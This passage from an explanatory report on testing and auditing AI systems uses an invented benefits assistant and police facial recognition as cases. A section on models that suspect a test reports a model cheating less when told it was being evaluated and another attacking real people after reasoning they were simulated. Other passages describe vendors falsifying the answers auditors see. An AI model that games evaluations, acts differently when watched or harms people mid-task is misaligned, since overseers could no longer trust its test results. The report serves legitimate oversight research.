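Other replies use evidence from outside the test. If engineers already have good reason to think a system is reliable, they need fewer clean tests to confirm it, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that this could make the testing of self-driving cars feasible. But an optimistic starting belief can affect the conclusion more than the tests do. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that the conclusion becomes very sensitive to such assumptions when there are few or no failures, so it uses the most pessimistic starting belief that fits what the engineers can justify. They may be able to justify very little about a new language model, because good results from the previous version do not show that the new one shares its strengths.

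Operators can also expose few people to a system at first and expand its use as evidence of safe operation accumulates, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls "confidence bootstrapping". The benefits agency could begin with 3,000 applications and have specialists check every one. If they found no serious failure, the bound would be 0.1%, so the agency should expect at most about 30 serious failures in the next 30,000 applications. It could decide whether 30 was tolerable before going on. This works only if the specialists would notice a failure and the vendor doesn't change the model between stages.

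Littlewood and Strigini never set a numerical limit on what testing can show, although others have often attributed one to them. If the evidence falls short of the requirement, they see two honest options: not using the system, or openly accepting a less demanding requirement as a political decision about risk. Suppose the head of the benefits agency decides to tolerate at most one false accusation of fraud per million applicants. The firm cannot show that the assistant meets that limit, so the agency should not let the assistant's recommendation alone trigger an accusation.

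## What testing cannot certify

Testing more files makes the firm's estimates of error rates more precise, but only for similar files handled in the same way. Even if the benefits assistant stays within every limit in the scope on 3,000 well-chosen files, it could do worse in its first month of use for reasons a larger sample would not have revealed, such as a change in the law or caseworkers no longer reading the files.

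### Models that score alike and behave differently

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. Two models with the same score on this test may perform differently on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 50 copies of an image-recognition model that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On the standard test, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test did not reliably predict its accuracy on damaged pictures.

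Many rules can fit the training data equally well, and which one training produces is more or less arbitrary. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Suppose that nearly everyone who received a bonus last year also earned too much to qualify for the benefit. An assistant that adds up the income and one that reacts to the word "bonus" would then get the same score. If employers pay low-paid staff a one-off bonus this year, the second assistant will recommend refusing thousands of eligible people.

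The medical evidence is closer to real use but less clear-cut. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin-condition model varied in accuracy on one skin type by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), though D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory. The general problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* warns that ordinary evaluation results may correlate poorly with behaviour in use and may miss faults that a new model introduces.

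If the firm tests the finished model that caseworkers will use, how other copies would have behaved doesn't matter until the vendor retrains the model, which can produce a different rule even from the same data. The firm also still has to find out which rule its one copy learned. It can do this with stress tests, such as adding a small bonus to a file while keeping the total income the same. If the recommendation doesn't change, the firm can report that these particular alterations had no effect, but not that untested ones would have none.

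### New applicants and new rules

The test files come from last year, but the assistant will work on next year's applications, which may differ. The 50 image models recognised 76% of standard photographs but only 26% of those in a collection that showed everyday objects in varied settings and positions. That collection also covered fewer kinds of object.

The overall error rate can change when only the mix of cases changes. For example, the assistant might wrongly recommend refusing 1% of eligible employees and 6% of eligible self-employed people. If 4% of eligible applicants are self-employed, the overall rate is 1.2%. If a recession raises their share to 15%, the overall rate becomes 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 6%, or 1.75%, although the assistant works as before. If the evaluator reports a rate for each group, the agency can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes.

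Policy changes are harder to allow for. If parliament raises the savings limit from €16,000 to €20,000, the right answer changes overnight for many people with savings between those amounts. Last year's test results would still show only how well the system applied the old law. Applicants also react to the system. Their advisers may notice that certain phrases lead to quick approval and start putting them in every letter.

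Testing on recent cases helps. OpenAI's method takes conversations from a recent release, removes identifying details, and has the new model respond from the same starting point. OpenAI has also examined whether outsiders could do something similar with public data. It had five models write new final answers to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with its estimates for real use. It was concerned that people now use AI differently from when they wrote the older conversations. The benefits agency can avoid this problem because it has the current files. It can run the assistant on this week's applications while caseworkers decide without seeing its output. This test still can't show how the assistant will perform under next year's law.

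### Tests that measure something else

A vendor may advertise a high score for "document reasoning" when the test consisted of multiple-choice questions about tidy invoices. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing language models. About 78% of the articles presenting these benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that their benchmark was valid.

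Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from exams that forbid calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not show how a model handles harder arithmetic. The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) still calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks using two ideas from psychology: scores should agree with those from tests of the same ability and differ from those from tests of other abilities.

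The testing firm has an advantage over most benchmark designers because it uses real files and the decision that caseworkers actually make. It shares their problem with vaguer criteria, such as whether the assistant's reasons match the file, because a marker may reward a fluent explanation that leaves out the decisive fact. The firm should therefore name each result after the task. For example, it should report that the assistant "read 98.4% of gross-pay figures correctly" rather than that it "understands applicants' income", which the firm could not defend.

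### Vendors that know the test

Bean and colleagues note that models do much worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, probably because the original questions were in the models' training data. This can happen without intent to cheat. A dishonest vendor can also change only the answers that the evaluator sees.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report on how Meta responded when Japanese regulators searched for scam advertisements. Meta tracked the regulators' search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the results, instead of filtering out scams systematically.

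Hiding unequal treatment can take very few changes. Suppose the evaluator compares how often the assistant recommends approval in two groups and tolerates a gap of ε. If the true gap is *d* and the smaller group has *n*ₘᵢₙ test files, a vendor must change at least

(*d* − ε) × *n*ₘᵢₙ

answers to pass. With 400 files split equally and a gap one percentage point over the limit, that is 0.01 × 200, or two answers.

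The evaluator can plant *k* files for which it already knows the system's honest answer. If the vendor changes *m* of its *n* answers, and each planted file has a probability *q* of going unrecognised, the chance of catching the vendor is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

With two changes, five planted files and *q* = 0.8, this is only 2%.

Godinot and colleagues propose having the vendor answer a larger set, say 2,000 files, and commit to its answers. The evaluator then retrieves 400 of those answers by a cryptographic method that hides which ones it took. By their formula, a vendor that changed about 220 answers would be at least 95% sure of passing, but the evaluator would catch it about 37% of the time with the five planted files. If the vendor changed only about ten answers, it would have roughly even odds of passing, and the chance of detection would fall back to 2%. In their calculations on three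 real datasets, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But where the smaller group made up only 8% of the data, the chance stayed very small even with 50 planted files.

The evaluator's own answer key is another defence, provided that it stays secret. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that a vendor who knows what the evaluator expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, as long as some fair set of answers fits those expectations. In the paper's simulated audits, which used US employment records and photographs of celebrities, a vendor could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Increasing the audit from 100 cases to as many as 5,000 eventually left the vendor no room to cheat in one of the four set-ups, which involved recognising smiles. Good models nearly always give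 the same answers about smiles, so altered answers stand out. In the other three set-ups, some unfairness stayed hidden.

Benefit rules give many files a right answer, so a secret answer key should work fairly well for testing the assistant. But it would not expose a vendor that sent the test files to a better, more expensive model, because those answers would be correct. The best protection is to make the test look like ordinary work. The agency controls the flow of applications, so it can let the evaluation firm mix invented ones into the 800 that arrive each day. The firm can then say that the results came from the service caseworkers use.

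Secrecy does not work if the evaluator colludes with the vendor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a vendor that acts through such an auditor. The second team that regrades the evaluator's work should therefore also choose some files itself.

### Models that suspect a test

An honest vendor may still supply a model that behaves differently under test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own investigations, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 had the most situational awareness, which includes recognising a test, of its recent models. Choosing a Chinese model would not avoid the problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in those models rose within months from almost nothing to near the American level. *How AI systems are becoming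 harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, warns more broadly that several of the properties that allow overseers to catch bad behaviour are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

Test awareness matters to an evaluator if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment that gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line made little difference for its predecessor (57% and 53%).

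*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) gives the best reason not to assume that models always behave better under test. Hsu and Arnesen studied how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

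Developers' own reports don't settle the question. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for an earlier model. But cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Evaluators should nevertheless take bad behaviour in a test seriously. During one of the British institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real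 people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model may have recognised the test.

None of these studies measured whether a model reads payslips more accurately when it is being tested. The firm can check by running the same 1,000 files with and without a line announcing an evaluation, then comparing both error rates with the rate on live applications. Matching rates would be reassuring, though the model might detect tests from other signs. The risk is greater for an agency whose model can act by itself, for instance by changing payment records. That agency should restrict what the model can do, because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how the model will behave later.

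### Caseworkers who follow or ignore the advice

A better model can lead to worse decisions. In the earlier example, caseworkers caught enough of the assistant's errors to cut wrongful refusals from 5% of eligible applicants to 2%. Suppose the vendor reduces the assistant's error rate to 3%, but caseworkers come to trust it and catch only 20% of the errors. The agency would then wrongly refuse 2.4% of eligible applicants, up from 2%.

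Experiments show that people defer to machines in this way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. Working conditions may add to the pressure to defer. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers. According to the official register, the caseworker makes the final decision. A civil society worker pointed out that nobody can tell from the register whether caseworkers are short of time, or have to justify in writing every departure from the tool's advice. The study presents this as a possible cause of error and does not measure how often it happens.

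The strongest evidence in favour of human oversight comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial with 4,681 cases in an American county. For randomly selected families, the teams deciding whether to investigate could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would end up in foster care. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with the tool, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. Gaps in harm between groups of children also halved, but that result was not statistically significant.

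The teams did not follow the score mechanically. Grimon and Mills could not lawfully let the tool decide alone, but they estimated that people with the tool would probably have done better than the tool by itself. The tool's developer supported the trial and co-leads the research programme that the trial belongs to, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable.

These results may not carry over to the benefits agency. The child-protection workers decided in teams of about five and had information the tool lacked, such as what the caller had just alleged. A benefits caseworker decides alone, after the assistant has processed the same file. Grimon and Mills also cite studies in other fields in which people overrode algorithms badly.

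*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several remedies, including making staff record a judgment before they see the recommendation and give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. The firm can test whether these remedies work by planting wrong recommendations in invented files. It could then report, for example, that caseworkers handling 20 files a day caught 60% of the planted errors, but it would have no basis for saying how many they would catch at 40 files a day.

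### Questions for parliament and the courts

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with 800 eligible in the first group and 600 in the second. An assistant that makes no mistakes approves 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. This is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but not if it means equal approval rates. To approve 70% of both groups, the assistant would have to refuse 100 eligible people in the first and approve 100 ineligible people in the second.

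Testing can measure both gaps, but it can't determine which one matters. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues model audits in which the auditor chooses the measure of fairness. They use equal approval rates because the measure is simple and common, and note that it is also the easiest for a vendor to manipulate. These are good reasons for researchers to choose a measure, but they don't give an evaluator the authority to decide what a benefits agency owes its applicants.

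Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define metrics and criteria themselves instead of accepting those a company has selected. That makes sense when the vendor would otherwise pick a flattering measure. For a public agency, however, the evaluator can propose measures and show what each would imply, but the choice belongs to parliament, the courts and the head of the agency. Similarly, the evaluator can report that the assistant uses an applicant's neighbourhood and that removing it changes 3% of recommendations, but a court must decide whether the law allows the agency to use that information.

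### A claim the evaluator can defend

Makers of aircraft and operators of nuclear plants often present their evidence as a safety case. This is a structured argument that starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each and states what the argument assumes. For the benefits assistant, the main claim might read:

> If the assumptions below hold, then with 95% confidence, caseworkers using version 3.2 wrongly refuse at most 1% of eligible applicants. This result covers only new applications, handled at no more than 20 files a day, from applicants like those in last year's random sample.

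| Assumption | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key is correct | Double review and 300 full audits | Facts that the reviewers and auditors all missed |
| The firm tested the service that caseworkers use | Invented files mixed into the daily flow | A vendor that recognises invented files |
| Current applications resemble last year's | Silent trial on this week's files | A recession or a new savings limit |
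| The model behaves the same outside tests | Runs with and without an announcement, and live results | A model that recognises tests by other signs |
| Caseworkers keep checking | Share of planted errors they catch | A backlog, or growing trust in the assistant |
| A 1% limit is acceptable | Published decision by the head of the agency | A court ruling or a new government |

Brundage and colleagues likewise want audit findings to include their assumptions and the conditions under which they are valid, and to expire when these no longer hold. They also warn against judging a whole system from a test of one part. The table makes that mistake easier to spot, because a test of the model alone would leave the line about caseworkers without evidence.

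The assumptions listed in a safety case may be false, and the list may omit some that nobody thought of. A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An independent adviser had supported its safety case. An official review in 2009 found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that the safety case had missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

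The structure therefore exposes the problem more than it solves it. It is still useful because a refused applicant's lawyer can challenge a particular line of the table, and the agency can assign someone to try to disprove each assumption. The agency can sometimes change the work so that the claim depends less on a doubtful assumption. For example, if caseworkers may agree too readily with the assistant, they can record their own decision first, and a second caseworker can settle any disagreement.

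## Reporting the result and keeping it current

The testing firm now has a claim it can defend about version 3.2 of the assistant. Most people will read it in someone else's summary, without its conditions and perhaps a year out of date. Something similar happened to the results of a careful test of the face-search software that British police use.

### Face searches at five settings

British police can compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The Home Office supplies the search system and asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute, to test it.

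For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras. They ran 3,513 searches for people who had a picture among about 180,000 reference photographs, and 3,914 for people who did not. When the software only had to rank candidates, it put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches.

A ranking always puts somebody first, even if the suspect is not in the database. Police can therefore set a threshold, a similarity score a candidate must reach before the software returns them. The table gives the share of searches that returned the suspect when the suspect was in the database, and the share that returned someone else when the suspect was not.

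| Threshold | Right person | Wrong person, all searches | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for white women returned a wrong person 0.1% of the time. A false match harms the person wrongly identified from the database, who is usually from the same group as the suspect. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the share of people the software found differed by group, at 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

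NPL used mostly clear photographs and a database about a hundredth the size of the real one, and it did not test the officers who check the matches. It also counted a system as equitable if the differences between groups were not statistically significant. At 0.85 the differences were not significant, but the test included only 60 Black women, so this is weak evidence that the software treats them equally.

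### What the police did with the results

The Home Office received draft findings in March 2024, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones (2026), in *Police*). Police chiefs learned of the bias that September and raised the threshold. They reversed the decision a month later after forces complained, according to internal documents reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey). The Home Office published NPL's report in December 2025, 21 months after receiving the draft. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

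The forces complained that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. That is a serious objection, because a search that returns nobody gives a detective no lead. But the published figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. In NPL's test, even a threshold of 0.90 missed only about 8% of the right people. Either real CCTV pictures score much lower than NPL's photographs, or many of the lost matches pointed to the wrong person, or both.

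The Home Office's summary said that, at the threshold police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches, and that it was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what the threshold was. In NPL's table, a rate above 99% implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where at least 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned somebody else. Readers can work this out only because the Home Office also published the full report.

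The Home Office's main reassurance was that a trained user and an investigator check every match, a step NPL had left out. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence, not evidence. In a few cases officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they questioned after a false match.

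Essex Police, which scans crowds with a different company's software, responded more openly. It commissioned two studies, and the first, from Cambridge University, found that the software was significantly better at recognising Black men on the watchlist than other people on it. The force paused its deployments. Three months later, NPL reported that the difference was not significant. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains that the force then consulted the police's chief scientific adviser and an ethics committee, and set the threshold at 55. According to NPL's analysis, lowering it to 51 would raise correct identifications by 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%, and the adviser doubted that this was worthwhile. Essex still made the decision itself, but outsiders can see and dispute its reasons.

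### The parts of an opinion

An opinion is harder to misread if the limits appear on the same page as the result. The testing firm's opinion might look like this, with invented results:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| System and use | Version 3.2 with its settings of 1 March, for new applications, at no more than 20 files per caseworker a day |
| Exclusions | Renewals, appeals, other benefits, documents outside the ten most common languages, security of the vendor's computers, long-term effects, fairness of the benefit rules |
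| Access received | Last year's files, logs, standing instructions, interviews with engineers and caseworkers |
| Access refused | Description of the underlying model's training data, which the vendor's supplier would not release |
| Criteria | Limits that the head of the agency published before testing |
| Finding, all applicants | 11 wrongful refusals among 2,100 eligible people (0.5%, upper bound 0.9%). Limit of 1% met |
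| Finding, self-employed | 5 wrongful refusals among 400 eligible people (1.25%, upper bound 2.6%). Limit of 1.5% not shown to be met |
| Assurance level | Moderate for the agency's use of the assistant, limited for the underlying model |
| Disagreement | The vendor would leave out three self-employed applicants who sent blurred photographs. The firm counted them because real applicants send such photographs |
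| Expiry | Twelve months after signature, or earlier if a trigger below applies |

The entry for system and use has to include settings and scale. In 2023, NPL tested another live system, made by the Japanese company NEC. At a threshold of 0.6, it falsely matched one person in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000 faces but one in 6,000 against a list of 10,000, according to Computer Weekly. "NPL found it accurate" would be true of both results but would hide the tenfold difference. Even careful readers can lose track of settings. Essex lists 55, 60 and 65 as the thresholds at which NPL found no significant bias, while Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* lists 55 and 63.

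Of the three verdicts, "not shown to be met" matters most. If the firm could only write "pass" or "fail", it would have to pass a group whose true rate may be 2.6%, or fail the assistant without proof. With the third verdict, the agency can pay for more test files or have caseworkers decide self-employed cases without the assistant.

The firm should also write the public summary. Its contract can require the agency and the vendor to quote the summary in full, including the sentence about self-employed applicants. The opinion should name its intended readers, because this can affect who may rely on it in court.

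### How sure the evaluator is

Accountants distinguish two degrees of confidence. In a yearly audit, they test records, confirm balances with banks and inspect stock until they can state positively that the accounts are fair in all material respects. This is reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. In a review, often of half-year figures, they mostly question managers and look for unusual changes in the numbers. This gives limited assurance, and they word the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the figures are materially wrong.

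Readers can easily take the negative form to mean more than it does. A firm that checked 20 of the assistant's recommendations and found no mistakes could honestly write that nothing had come to its attention, although the assistant might be failing on one file in seven. An evaluator that uses this wording should state in the same sentence how much it examined. Accountants who cannot get enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and AI evaluators should do the same.

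Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Evidence | What could still be wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months of queries, some internal documents and interviews | Practice may differ from the documents, and the company may be hiding something | $300,000 to $600,000 |
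| 2, moderate | Months of work with logs, decision records and staff from several departments; repeats of the company's own tests; a check that the tested model is the one in use | Faults in areas the auditor did not sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years of continuous monitoring, full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
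| 4, very high | Several independent teams, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. In January 2026, Brundage's team judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

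An agency can adapt the scale by grading each claim separately. The testing firm read the agency's logs, interviewed its caseworkers and mixed invented files into the daily flow to check which version was running. That is roughly level 2 evidence about how the agency uses the assistant. The firm has only the vendor's word about how the underlying model was trained, which is level 1 evidence at best. A single grade would overstate the evidence for one claim or understate it for the other. NPL's face-search test would also get two grades, because it gave strong evidence about the software and none about what investigators do with a match.

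Level 1 may be enough for a tool that sorts an agency's post. A system that can lead to someone being arrested or losing their income should have level 2. Most agencies couldn't justify the price of level 3, but they can afford a simple version of its continuous monitoring.

### Changes that end an opinion

Under M-25-21, US agencies must plan to reassess a system after a "significant modification". OMB defines this as an update to the system, or to the conditions or context of its use, that meaningfully alters its impact and makes "prior evaluations, training, or documentation misleading". The definition sensibly covers a new use of unchanged software. But an agency often can't tell whether a change has altered the system's impact until it has tested the change.

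Changing a setting can alter a system's error rates without any change to its code. In NPL's test, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 raised false matches for Black women from 1.2% to 9.9%. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, and NPL found settings at which it shows no significant differences between groups. However, police may later change the national settings "as a matter of operational policy", according to a second Home Office *Summary* (2025). NPL's finding would not cover the new settings.

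The benefits agency needs triggers that leave less to judgment:

- **Vendor updates.** Before a new version goes live, the firm runs 1,000 recent files through both versions. If the recommendations differ on 30 files, specialists need to mark only those 30, because they have already marked the old version's answers. The firm replaces some of the files each time so that the vendor can't learn them.
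- **New applicants.** If parliament opens the benefit to students, or a listed group's share of applications grows by half, the firm tests that group's files separately.
- **New rules or working conditions.** A change in the savings limit ends the opinion, as does a month in which caseworkers average more than 20 files a day.

Brundage and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on how large a change should require a new audit, and warn auditors against overreacting. If a vendor has to pay €20,000 for tests each time it corrects a spelling mistake, it will stop correcting them. Keeping an old version has risks too. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec, which makes the police's face-search software, cut the rate of false matches in its worst-affected group from 1.9% to 0.5% between 2018 and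 2024, but the police were still using an older version.

### A monthly sample with a stopping point

Some changes happen gradually and have no specific date, such as caseworkers coming to trust the assistant or a new kind of payslip spreading from one employer to the next. M-25-21 requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI and to have a plan for stopping it when performance is not "at an appropriate level", but it lets the agencies decide what that level is.

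Suppose the benefits agency decides 16,700 applications a month, of which 11,700 come from eligible people, and refuses 5,000. If it wrongly refused 1% of eligible applicants, which is its limit, that would be 117 people a month, or 2.3% of all refusals. Specialists should therefore sample refusals rather than all applications, because at that rate 300 random refusals would include about seven wrongful ones, and 300 random applications only about two.

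The agency could switch the assistant off if the specialists find 12 or more wrongful refusals in a month's sample of 300. If they find 8 to 11, it could draw another sample of 300 within two weeks.

| True rate of wrongful refusals | Expected in the sample | Chance of 8 or more | Chance of 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (as tested) | 3.5 | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% (the limit) | 7 | 40% | 5% |
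| 2% | 14 | 97% | 74% |

If the rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the agency would have about a 93% chance of stopping within two months. With a lower stopping point, it would stop sooner but have more false alarms. At 20 minutes a file, a single review of the sample takes about 100 hours a month.

If self-employed people made up 4% of refusals, the sample would include only about 12 of them. The agency should therefore add files for each listed group and combine several months' results.

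Stopping also causes harm if applications pile up. The agency could begin by hiding only the assistant's refusal recommendations from caseworkers. It must also reopen the refusals it has made since the last satisfactory sample. At a rate of 2%, each month's refusals would include about 234 people who should have received the money.

### Who must respond

The evaluator reports its findings, and the agency decides how to act on them. If the testing firm could switch the assistant off, it would be managing the programme and would later have to judge its own decision. But someone must be required to respond to the findings, or they can be ignored.

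In the police case, responsibility was divided. The Home Office, which provided the system, commissioned NPL so that the forces using the system could check that they were meeting their equality duties (Jones (2025), in *Police*). The police chiefs' council set the threshold, so it could withdraw a safeguard in a month without explaining itself to the public or the regulator. In November 2026 the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposed an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

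The benefits agency could adopt these rules, with invented deadlines:

| Event | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds a limit breached or not shown to be met | Head of the agency accepts or rejects the finding in writing, with reasons and a date for any repair | 20 working days |
| Evaluator finds a fault in the product | Vendor explains the cause and proposes a repair | 10 working days |
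| Monthly sample reaches 12 | Head of operations switches off the assistant and has no discretion to wait | 1 working day |
| Sign of serious harm outside the sample | Head of operations or chair of the audit committee may suspend the assistant | At once |
| Restart after a stop | Head of the agency signs, after the evaluator has tested the repair | No deadline |
| Proposal to loosen a limit or the stopping point | Head of the agency publishes the reasons and the expected errors under the old and new rules | Before the change |

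Under the last rule, the police chiefs could still have lowered their threshold, but they would have had to publish the false-match rates for each group beside the 56% and 14% figures, and then defend the choice.

### What to publish

The case for publishing full evaluations is that an agency releasing only part of one will tend to choose the flattering part. London's Metropolitan Police announced that a trial in Croydon had scanned almost half a million faces with "just one false alert". Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that nobody outside the force could check this because it had not released the full evaluation. Full reports also help other agencies considering the same product. Canada already requires departments to publish a peer review, or at least a summary of it, before launch.

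There are good reasons to withhold some details. If the firm discovers that a line of hidden text makes the assistant recommend approval, publishing the exact text would invite people to use it before the vendor fixes the fault. Publishing the test files would let the vendor train on them and would expose applicants' personal information. A caseworker who admits to accepting recommendations without reading them will say less next time if the report names her.

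None of these reasons applies to error rates, settings or exclusions. The case for keeping the police threshold secret is weak, because a suspect who knew it still could not run the software against the custody photographs to find his own score. The authorities already publish thresholds for live cameras. Essex gives its threshold as 55, and the government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* lists 0.64 for the port of Holyhead.

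A broader argument for confidentiality is that officials will commission fewer or gentler tests if they must publish embarrassing results. That may well be true where testing is voluntary, but it is a better argument for making evaluations compulsory than for keeping them secret. NPL described bias in its draft findings 21 months before the public learned of it.

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to a company's board and sometimes its regulators, and a redacted one to the public. The benefits agency's audit office already receives every draft under the firm's contract. The public version can permanently leave out names and test files, and can withhold the details of an unrepaired security fault for up to 90 days. If the vendor has not repaired the fault by then, the agency should stop using the assistant on uploaded documents, because someone else may already have found it.

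## Who is liable to the people harmed

In the invented case, the testing firm approves version 3.2 of the assistant and the agency starts using it. In June the assistant counts a cleaner's one-off insurance payment as monthly income, and a caseworker accepts its recommendation to refuse her claim. She is entitled to €900 a month. After six months she wins an appeal and receives €5,400 in arrears. By then she has lost her flat, paid €700 in interest on a loan and needed treatment for depression. The firm could have caught the fault, but it left files with such payments out of its sample and didn't say so in its report.

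She would probably get the arrears in any of the countries discussed here. Whether anyone must also compensate her for the flat, the loan and the illness depends on whom she sues and where.

### Claims against the agency

An appeal is usually the quickest remedy for someone refused a benefit. A tribunal or hearing officer looks at the facts again and can award the benefit. In judicial review, a judge decides whether the agency acted lawfully and can cancel the refusal or order the agency to stop using the AI assistant. Neither procedure normally compensates the applicant for harm suffered while waiting.

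To win damages from the government, an American applicant has to get past sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government for money without its consent. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows claims for federal employees' negligence where a private person would be liable. The Act excludes claims over decisions that involve policy judgment, which probably include buying an AI assistant. It also excludes claims for misrepresentation and for the acts of independent contractors. Suing under the Constitution doesn't help much either. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), the Supreme Court refused damages to people whose disability benefits the government had wrongly stopped, because Congress had already provided appeals and back pay.

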